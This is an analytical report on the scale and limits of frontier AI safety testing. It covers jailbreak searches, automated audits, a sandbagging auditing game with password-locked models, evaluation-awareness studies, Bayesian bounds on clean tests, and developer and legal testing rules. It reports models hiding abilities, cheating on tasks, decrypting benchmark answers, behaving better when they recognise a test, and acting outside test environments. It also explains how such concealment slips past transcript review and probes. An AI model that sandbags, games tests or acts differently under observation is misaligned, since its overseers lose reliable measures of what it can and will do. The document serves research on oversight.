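Red-teaming results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the threat model. FAR.AI's search (Timm and colleagues) found no universal jailbreak among 1,500 candidates in the week of 13 July, whereas the UK institute had found them in every round of its testing earlier that summer. OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks reported before FAR.AI's search, which may explain part of the difference, but the two searches were also very different. FAR.AI used fixed candidates and left out methods that adapt to the model's responses. It considers those methods more effective against well-defended systems but much more expensive.

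The institute's testers could adapt, and they had privileges that no outside attacker has. They saw the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and its verdicts as they worked. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI also gave the institute models with some protections removed and switched off individual safeguards on request. An outsider would probably need longer than the institute did, so a developer making a safety claim can treat the institute's time as a cautious estimate of an attacker's. But nobody has measured how much longer an outsider would need.

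A search that finds no jailbreaks can still miss many, even of the kind it looks for. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of such candidates work. FAR.AI's components allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample is representative, up to 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5, and at more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists to be found this way. The second figure is a lower bound that depends on how much FAR.AI searched, so a longer unsuccessful search would have raised it. It is also within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice attackers. To rule out success by such an attacker on this evidence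 alone, FAR.AI would have to search more and include the adaptive methods.

The automatic scorer may have undercounted successes. When people checked 600 replies, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At the overall miss rate, a jailbreak that works on 95% of requests would score only about 73%, which is below the 75% threshold, so it would not count. The human check found few false alarms, so FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

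An unsuccessful search by one person is particularly weak evidence that no break exists. In Gray Swan's November challenge, 4,508 participants achieved more than 150,000 breaks in total, but only 1,179 of the participants achieved any. A developer who hired one participant at random and saw them fail would have learned very little. The developer would have needed ten randomly chosen participants for a 95% chance that at least one would find a break. Trained red teamers are much better than the average participant, but they also differ in skill, so several independent teams provide better evidence than one team working the same total hours.

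### AI attackers and automated audits

Developers have responded to rising human effort by automating the search. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia processor, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an illustrative $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, enough to pay for about 5,000 hours of expert time at $200 an hour.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. Against the full safeguards, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0% at first and fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them, but that result applies only to this one attack. The UK institute's testers still bypassed the safeguards within hours, helped by their extra access, so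 extensive automated search did not replace brief testing by skilled people.

OpenAI also had people from four outside organisations test the safeguards for more than a month, and says it dealt with all their findings before launch. These teams have worked on several of its models, so they do not have to start from scratch each time. This is one way the human effort per model can fall even as the search becomes harder.

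Automated attackers improve along with the models they test. A developer can replace last year's attacker with a better one without taking up staff time. In September 2026, OpenAI used its latest internal attackers for new rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra. It also replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which takes little effort but checks only for old weaknesses.

Testers can also make the search itself more efficient. Many automated attacks use a second model to judge each attempt and guide the next. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger judge helped to pick the best single attempt but made no difference to whether any of 25 attempts succeeded. Testers can therefore use a weaker judge that needs less compute during the search and score everything afterwards. FAR.AI screened candidates on a few requests and ran only the survivors on the full set. Testing all 1,500 candidates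 with all 360 requests on four models would have taken more than two million runs. However, screening can discard a candidate that would have worked.

If automated search follows Böhme and Falk's pattern, these savings only postpone the problem. A developer that doubles its computing budget with each model would find about the same number of new jailbreaks each time. To find more, it has to change how it searches, and so far the new ideas have come mostly from people.

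Gray Swan combines the two by collecting attacks from the public and running benchmarks automatically on new models. It has paid participants over $1 million in prizes since September 2024. The benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons now cover 54 models each, so the human work is reused across many models. In early December 2026, Gray Swan listed these rates for recent models. The first two columns give the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, and the third gives the share of ordinary tasks on which an agent cheated.

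| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on biology against GPT-6.2 Astra after 24 attempts. In the November challenge, break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold spread among models available at the same time. When rates are this high, a few thousand attempts are enough to measure a model's robustness quite precisely, so testing doesn't need to grow exponentially. A few thousand attempts would not be enough if rates fell to one in a million, or if the claim were about universal jailbreaks.

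The cheating column comes from 25 fixed scenarios and measures propensity. Automation has gone further in this kind of testing. In an automated audit, one model plays the user and sets up situations in which the tested model might misbehave, and another scores the results. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. An audit can cover many scenarios in the time a person needs for a few, but a model that detects the audit may behave better than usual.

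OpenAI replays real conversations rather than inventing scenarios. It takes past conversations with the previous model, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. Using this method, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would breach the harassment policy 8.6 times per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, whose true rates it knew, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The staff time required hardly depends on how capable the model is. But the method samples ordinary use of an older model, so it provides little evidence about determined attackers or new uses.

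## Abilities that a test fails to show

A capability test can miss an ability the model has because nothing the testers try brings it out, much as a red team can miss a jailbreak. In an inability argument, the term *g* in the condition a + g < T accounts for this gap. The gap may arise because the testers elicited the ability badly, because the model is sandbagging, or because the model recognises the test and behaves differently, whether or not it is concealing anything.

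Testers can work harder to shrink the gap left by poor elicitation, though they can't easily tell when they have finished. Only particular methods work against sandbagging, and the best of them need access that outside testers often lack. If a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, repeating the test adds almost nothing.

### Better elicitation

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a model after its main training, including tools such as a web browser, better prompts, supporting software and choosing the best of several answers. They compared the methods by how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the methods matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute,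 and some matched more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Those figures come from very old models, and each is for one particular benchmark. They still show why a test of the bare model is weak evidence of what its users will get out of it. On current models, a larger token budget alone can multiply the length of the tasks a model completes.

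More recently, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested prompting and further training in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They tried worked examples and 16 system prompts (standing instructions given to a model) on several open models. The gains were erratic. Different models improved with different prompts, and prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised scores too.

Further training gave larger gains. The researchers trained models repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that was not deliberately underperforming, by 10 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. Training it on a demonstration of a coding task raised its reasoning score by the same amount. Another model that was not deliberately underperforming gained 10 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A tester who stopped at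 the first score would have underestimated both models.

Training can also make a model look more able than it is. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training on one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models only had to repeat the moves they had seen.

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can also overstate a model's ability. Suppose a tester tries 16 prompts, none of which helps, and each score has an independent standard error of 5 percentage points. The best score will on average be about 9 points above the true level by luck alone. Reducing that to 3 points by running every prompt more often would take nine times as many runs. Rerunning only the winning prompt on fresh questions would add only about 6% more runs.

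Knowing when to stop is harder, because little improvement from further rounds shows only that the current methods have reached their limit. A new method may raise the scores again.

### Models trained to hide an ability

To study sandbagging, researchers need a model that they know is hiding an ability. They can make one by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless its input contains a particular string. They can then confirm the ability by supplying the string. Greenblatt and colleagues used such models in 2024 and, according to Taylor and colleagues, found that training on a few correct examples recovers the locked ability.

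A real tester does not know which models are locked, and has to distinguish a model that is hiding an ability from one that is weak. Taylor and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this in a blinded game. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which hid an ability. A blue team of the same size received the models and their test scores and had to identify the two. It had 160 person-hours in which it could not train the models, then another 80 with training allowed. It also had a weak model that it knew to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B, for comparison.

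| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's belief that it was hiding an ability | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a weaker model on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to do badly on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but made it overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but made it switch languages | 91% | 49% |
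| Yew | Honest: a weak model padded with idle layers | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the game can't give a reliable detection rate, and how each method failed is more informative than the score. The team may also have exaggerated its beliefs, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win.

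Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's wrong answers resembled a weaker model's genuine mistakes. The red team had trained Cedar to copy the probabilities that a real small model gives to each token. The blue team found nothing suspicious in its answers and concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy. The blue team was suspicious of Yew, a copy of the model it trusted, because it expected a model that looked so large to do better.

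Prompting also misled the blue team. Cedar gained less from the extra prompts than Yew and the trusted model did. The team suspected Oak mainly because prompting raised its score on hacking challenges by 8 points, but several honest models improved by as much.

Linear probes did better. These are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activations, here to distinguish statements made under instructions to be honest from those made under instructions to be dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also set off the probes, as the red team had intended, and the probes could not detect Oak's sandbagging. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on their results.

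Training on a single demonstration brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. Cedar did better after this training than it did with its password. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on hacking challenges, but the researchers did so afterwards and saw a gain of about 35 points. Oak's password restores only 13 points, so the training removed the sandbagging, but the gain greatly overstated how much there had been.

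With more hours, the blue team would therefore probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew, but it would still have raised some false alarms. Baobab's 10-point gain on science questions came from real, untapped ability, which the blue team had no way to tell from hidden ability.

The false alarms matter less for an inability argument than they seem to, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, not why it underperformed. A tester can train every model on a demonstration before scoring it and use the higher score, which deals with both poor elicitation and sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure.

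Checking for hidden abilities also takes more effort as testers cover more abilities. Cedar hid its ability across many kinds of task, and a demonstration of one task usually improved its performance on others, but training Oak on reasoning or coding did not raise its hacking score. Testers don't know in advance which kind of model they have, so they need a demonstration for each kind of task. A stronger model can write one for a weak model, but people may have to write them for the strongest models. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, a person's solution to one 100-hour task costs $10,000.

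For some tasks the method may not work at all. An open-ended research problem has no example solution to imitate, and imitating someone else's solution can disrupt how a reasoning model works. Testers could instead reward the model for good results and let it find its own approach, but they would need a reliable judge of those results. They would also have nothing to reward if the model never showed the ability.

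The methods a tester can use also depend on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it queries can read its answers and vary the prompts, the methods that did worst in the game. Probes require access to the model's internal activations, and training requires its weights or a way to fine-tune it through the developer. An outside tester with only query access could spend far more than 160 hours without catching a model like Cedar.

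### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is easier to find than sandbagging because it appears in models that nobody trained to have it. Several groups have tried to measure how it grows with capability.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (September 2025) looked for evaluation awareness inside the models. For each layer of a model, the researchers averaged the activations produced by prompts that hint at a test, did the same for prompts that look like ordinary use, and took the difference as a direction. They then checked how well that direction separated 400 other prompts of the two kinds. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

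The study reports results for 15 models from four families (Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1), ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. The distance of AUROC from 0.5 rose with the number of parameters *N* as a power law:

awareness ∝ N^b

The paper presents this as a way to forecast awareness in larger models but gives no value for *b*. It also excludes the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. For each model, it uses the layer that gave the best result. Larger models have more layers to choose from, which could explain some of the rise.

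*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect of size. It tested how well 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, could judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to a model's AUROC, while instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17. The September study could not have detected the effect of instruction tuning because it included only instruction-tuned models.

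Much of this apparent awareness was sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some test questions looked like casual chat, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Several models that had done well before scored close to chance.

But a model's answers can also understate what it has detected. When the researchers reworded test and ordinary prompts in a further experiment, one model's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, though a probe on its internal state still separated them almost perfectly. Testers who make a test look more natural and then ask the model whether it noticed the test could therefore be falsely reassured.

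Nayan and colleagues compared six measures that researchers had taken as signs of evaluation awareness. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. In that pair, models that were better at recognising tests in conversation were less swayed by how a harmful request was framed. These models did not have a stronger internal signal, however. A rising score on one measure is therefore poor evidence that models are becoming more likely to hide anything.

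These are small models. Among the most capable models, awareness of being tested has become common in less than two years. Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, recalls in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Apollo first saw it arise unprompted with Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

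Anthropic now also checks whether a model recognizes a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, an AI judge with access to internal readouts concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The shares for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. The 13% for Sonnet 4.5 came from a different measure, so it can't be combined with these figures into one trend.

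OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, similarly identifies evaluation awareness as a reason that fixed tests may not predict its models' behaviour elsewhere. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

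### Which way recognition pushes the result

Recognising a test can make a model look more able than it is, rather than safer or less able. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. That raised its score, so a tester would have overestimated its ability to find obscure information on the web.

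Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for models whose output most often included a wrong guess about what the test was measuring. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions.

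Nayan and colleagues found that open models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests as originally worded. The rate fell to 13.2% when they told the models that a grader would assess the reply, and to 12.2% when they described the situation as real. Since describing the situation as real also lowered the rate, good behaviour under observation cannot by itself explain the change.

The evidence on Claude models is more worrying. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which researchers suppressed a model's internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. Apparently, the model had behaved well in the audit partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

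### What a hundred clean tests can show

A simple calculation shows how much this possibility weakens an inability argument. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, each test has an independent 5% chance of revealing the ability; otherwise, every test is clean.

An able model gets through 100 tests without revealing anything with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is able after 100 clean tests is

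0.1 × 0.0059 / (0.1 × 0.0059 + 0.9) ≈ 0.07%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an able model recognises all tests of this kind and hides the ability in every one. Let *q* be the initial chance that the model is able, *h* the chance that an able model hides in this way, and *d* the chance that one test reveals an ability the model isn't hiding. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the model is able is

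q[h + (1 − h)(1 − d)^n] / (q[h + (1 − h)(1 − d)^n] + 1 − q)

As *n* grows, the term with the power vanishes, but *h* stays. The result can't fall below

qh / (qh + 1 − q) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

| Clean tests | If the model never hides | If there is a 20% chance that it hides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| 20 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| 50 | 0.85% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 0.0004% | 2.2% |

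The first 50 tests are well worth running whether or not the model may be hiding abilities. If it may be, the second hundred tests lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, because by then nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that it is hiding them.

The odds that the model is able start at 1 to 9. Clean tests, however many, can lower them by at most a factor of 1/*h*, which is 5 here, so the floor is 1 to 45. Getting the risk below 1% requires an *h* below about 9%, and getting it below 0.1% requires an *h* below 0.9%. A stricter claim therefore needs stronger evidence that the model isn't hiding, which these tests can't provide.

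The floor arises because a model that recognises this kind of test would hide the ability in every one, so more tests of the same kind cannot lower the risk below it. If the model instead recognised each test independently, with a probability of 20%, each test would still have a 4% chance of revealing the ability. A hundred clean tests would then reduce the risk to 0.19%, and 126 would do as well as the original 100, so occasional recognition only means that somewhat more tests are needed.

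A different kind of test can lower the risk below this floor, which no number of ordinary tests can do. Suppose that, after the 100 clean tests, testers train the model on one demonstration, and that this training would reveal the ability 90% of the time even if the model were hiding it. If the training reveals nothing, the risk falls from 2.2% to 0.23%.

The 90% figure is generous, given the evidence. Even if we count the two sandbagging models in a practice round of the auditing game, training would have four successes in four attempts. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a method that works only 47% of the time, which would reduce the risk only to about 1.2%.

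More realistic tests also help. Suppose an able model has only a 5% chance of recognising both the old tests and a new, more natural set. Ten clean tests from the new set lower the risk from 2.2% to 1.6%, and a hundred lower it to about 0.6%. Money is better spent on making tests convincing than on running more of the old ones. Realism takes work, though. AIAIAI.FYI advises software builders to make the data and tool responses in a test environment realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal the test to the model.

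The calculation also suggests that this kind of test would give less and less assurance as models become more capable, even if the developer ran far more of them. For a better model, testers might start with a 30% chance that it has the ability and a 40% chance that it would hide the ability if it had it. If they could rule out hiding, 100 clean tests would still cut the chance that the model has the ability to 0.25%, but with hiding possible, no number of clean tests would bring it below 14.6%.

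Apollo Research ran into a similar limit when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo judged the model to be so aware of being tested that Apollo could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### How likely hiding is

Nobody has measured the 20% chance of hiding used in the example, and there are good reasons to think it is far too high for today's models. In the main experiments on sandbagging, the models hid an ability because researchers had trained them to. Taylor and colleagues think a current model probably would not sandbag reliably without being caught unless it had been specifically trained to. Where a model has recognised an ordinary benchmark, as Opus 4.6 did, it has used that knowledge to score higher. If the chance of hiding is 1%, the floor is only 0.11%, which may be acceptable for many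 claims.

Part of the reply is that models became aware of being tested without anyone inducing it. OpenAI found that o3 and later models came to reason more about the test situation during training that aimed only at making them more capable. Developers will continue such training whatever researchers do in their experiments.

Some early evidence also suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour without special training. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. If the result holds up, a test that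 Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating about fivefold, and repeating the test, even a thousand times more, would not correct that error.

This reply is much stronger against propensity arguments than against inability arguments. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it was told about the benchmark, and the Claude model in Anthropic's experiment behaved worse when it was less aware of the test, but neither result shows a model pretending to lack an ability. A high value of *h* is therefore reasonable for claims that a model would not misbehave, while the evidence so far supports a low value for claims that it lacks an ability.

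That low value depends on how the developer trained the model. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with superficial training may only teach the model to conceal it. A malicious developer could do the same on purpose. In both cases the model would be more like Cedar or Oak than like a model that reasons its way to deception, so the experiments with trained models are directly relevant. A developer who has tried to remove an ability should therefore fine-tune the model on demonstrations of that ability before claiming that it is gone.

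If a model has to reason in order to hide an ability, testers may be able to read the plan in what it writes. Password-locked models underperform without such reasoning, so they leave no plan to read. This is a reason to expect real sandbagging to be easier to catch than Cedar's, at least while models write out their reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

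Developers could narrow the uncertainty by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, as well as how often it recognises one. They can suppress the internal signal of recognition and test again, as Anthropic did, or compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Without one, outsiders know that 43% of the audit transcripts are in doubt but not how much to correct the results.

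## How much testing the rules require and how much is done

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much testing to do. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not set an amount of testing that rises with capability, and neither do the main laws on frontier AI. Under some rules, capability, or a stand-in for it, determines when a developer has to test again. These rules affect how many rounds of testing a developer runs, but the developer still chooses the number of tasks, the token budget and the hours of expert search.

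### What triggers a new round

Anthropic used to have the most precise trigger for testing. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to undergo one, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a fourfold increase means the new model does as well on relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training compute. For a model that met neither condition, the rule was "no further testing is necessary".

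If effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, a developer reaches the fourfold trigger every

12 × ln 4 / ln G months

Anthropic's current policy gives ninefold annual growth as an example of ordinary progress. At that rate the trigger would come every 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress were twice as fast, or 81-fold a year, the trigger would come every 3.8 months. The number of rounds therefore depended on how fast models were improving, not on how capable they already were. At a steady rate of progress, total effort would grow only if each round took more work.

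The policy required Anthropic to map the likely threats, show with "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills, and elicit its abilities with resources comparable to those of realistic attackers. It did not set the size of a testing round, which Anthropic aimed to finish in about a month.

Anthropic had already lengthened its fixed interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024, to avoid rushed and lower-quality elicitation, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It also admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to show the sixfold margin for further scaling mentioned in the policy, and that no current technique could predict such a margin with confidence.

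The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer includes the fourfold trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no number for "significantly".

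A precise trigger for testing is of little use if the tests cannot give a clear answer. When Anthropic (2026) explained its February rewrite of the policy, it did not mention the fourfold trigger, but it described its tests as inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

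The new policy recommends better evidence for more capable models, but its recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers don't. A developer can argue that a less capable model won't commit serious sabotage largely by pointing to what it cannot do. Once models can automate the work of top research teams, they may also do much of the safety analysis, and the developer should check whether they have manipulated the evidence.

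Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, except for low-risk deployments such as access for a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google DeepMind believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it if a model might reach a capability threshold before the next assessment. The margin between the two has to be larger if progress is faster or tests are less frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability threshold is a time horizon *T*, that horizons double every *D* months, and that the developer tests every *m* months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than

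T / 2^(m/D)

For a 40-hour threshold and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alert threshold is about 13 hours with tests every six months and 22 hours with tests every three. A developer can therefore test less often if it accepts earlier alerts. Google DeepMind's framework allows for both more frequent testing and adjusted alert thresholds in response to faster progress.

The framework also lets Google DeepMind judge its models' AI research ability partly by how much they speed up the company's own work, evidence that takes less effort to gather. Attackers may work much harder than the company's testers to draw out a dangerous ability, but the company does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the latest changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement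 with limited external accountability.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that depends directly on capability. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI must monitor all tests that involve tools, and all reinforcement learning (training by reward), for models at least as capable as Sol. In August, when it decided that its Astra model might have crossed Critical, its higher threshold for hacking ability, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. This is the clearest case of required effort rising with capability, but the effort goes into containing the model rather than measuring what it can do.

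| Developer | What is fixed | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Whether a model is "significantly more capable" |
| Google DeepMind | An assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment | Whether a later version needs another |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of tests with tools for models at Sol's level or above | How much evidence is enough |

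In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on training that all developers would share. They would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not cross a limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln(probability) of 87.5. If one developer's software splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other's into 160, the log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.55, so the second model looks closer to the limit although it predicts no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this particular difference.

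### What the laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. METR (2025) drafted a template for companies that have to follow the code and California's law, with sections on "qualified model evaluation teams" and "adequate model evaluation resources". A regulator could use the word "adequate" to demand more testing of a more capable model, but the word does not specify how much testing is enough.

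California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, developers must publish reports "summarizing their catastrophic risk assessments" before they deploy powerful new models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and pay penalties if they break the commitments in their own frameworks. The law therefore enforces whatever testing a developer has promised, which gives developers an incentive to make modest or vague promises. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the law and says its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

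New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The interval between audits is fixed, so if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold from one audit to the next. An audit also adds testing only if the auditors examine the evidence about the models. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review, but it covers compliance with procedures, not whether the conclusions are right.

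The federal government relies on a "voluntary framework", announced in a June 2026 executive order, that would give it access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order's description gives no minimum amount of testing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing the government does.

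### How much time and access testers get

The Frontier Model Forum described common practice in 2025. Developers can compare a new model with an older one on benchmarks within days. Testing a model near a threshold may take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The Forum considered full simulations of a threat too expensive to repeat for every model and suggested running them periodically. Larger jumps in ability call for earlier and more thorough testing. Some developers skip these assessments for models trained with less than a certain amount of compute.

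Outside testers often get less time. Some told Axios in July that they now had days with a model instead of weeks, which is too short for METR's usual time-horizon measurement. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

A developer's limit on tokens per minute can constrain testing as much as the budget does. AISI's hacking test has 355 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, or 17.75 billion tokens at most. At 2 million tokens a minute, that many tokens would take about six days. If the tokens per run grow 6.9-fold in a year, one of the rates estimated earlier, the same number of runs would take about 43 days. A 30-day testing window would become too short after about ten months unless the developer raised the limit.

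Some teams get much longer to test. Four outside organisations tested GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and quotes OpenAI's head of preparedness as saying that automation had achieved "a good balance". Automation can speed up benchmark runs, but it helps less with studies of what people can do with a model.

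*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

No developer appears to have published its total spending on evaluation alongside the cost of training a model. The three developers' policies set no minimum budget or staffing level for evaluation, and no standard public account of independent testers' resources exists.

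OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At full speed, an A100 performs about 3 × 10^14 operations a second, so the search took roughly 8 × 10^23 operations. If training the model took 10^26 operations, which is only an assumption, the search used less than 1% as much computation. This comparison leaves out staff and all other testing, so it doesn't measure what share of OpenAI's resources goes to evaluation.

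### The cost of containing a test

In several incidents in 2026, models acted outside their test environments. Developers responded by tightening some tests and suspending others.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much inference compute (the compute for running a model) as the activity it monitors, though the share varies widely. With monitoring at that rate, AISI's hacking test would cost $4,260 instead of $3,550. If the share stays the same, monitoring makes every test more expensive but does not make costs grow faster.

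The delays were probably a bigger burden. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. Many training and testing jobs also had to wait for more secure systems. Monitoring also needs staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

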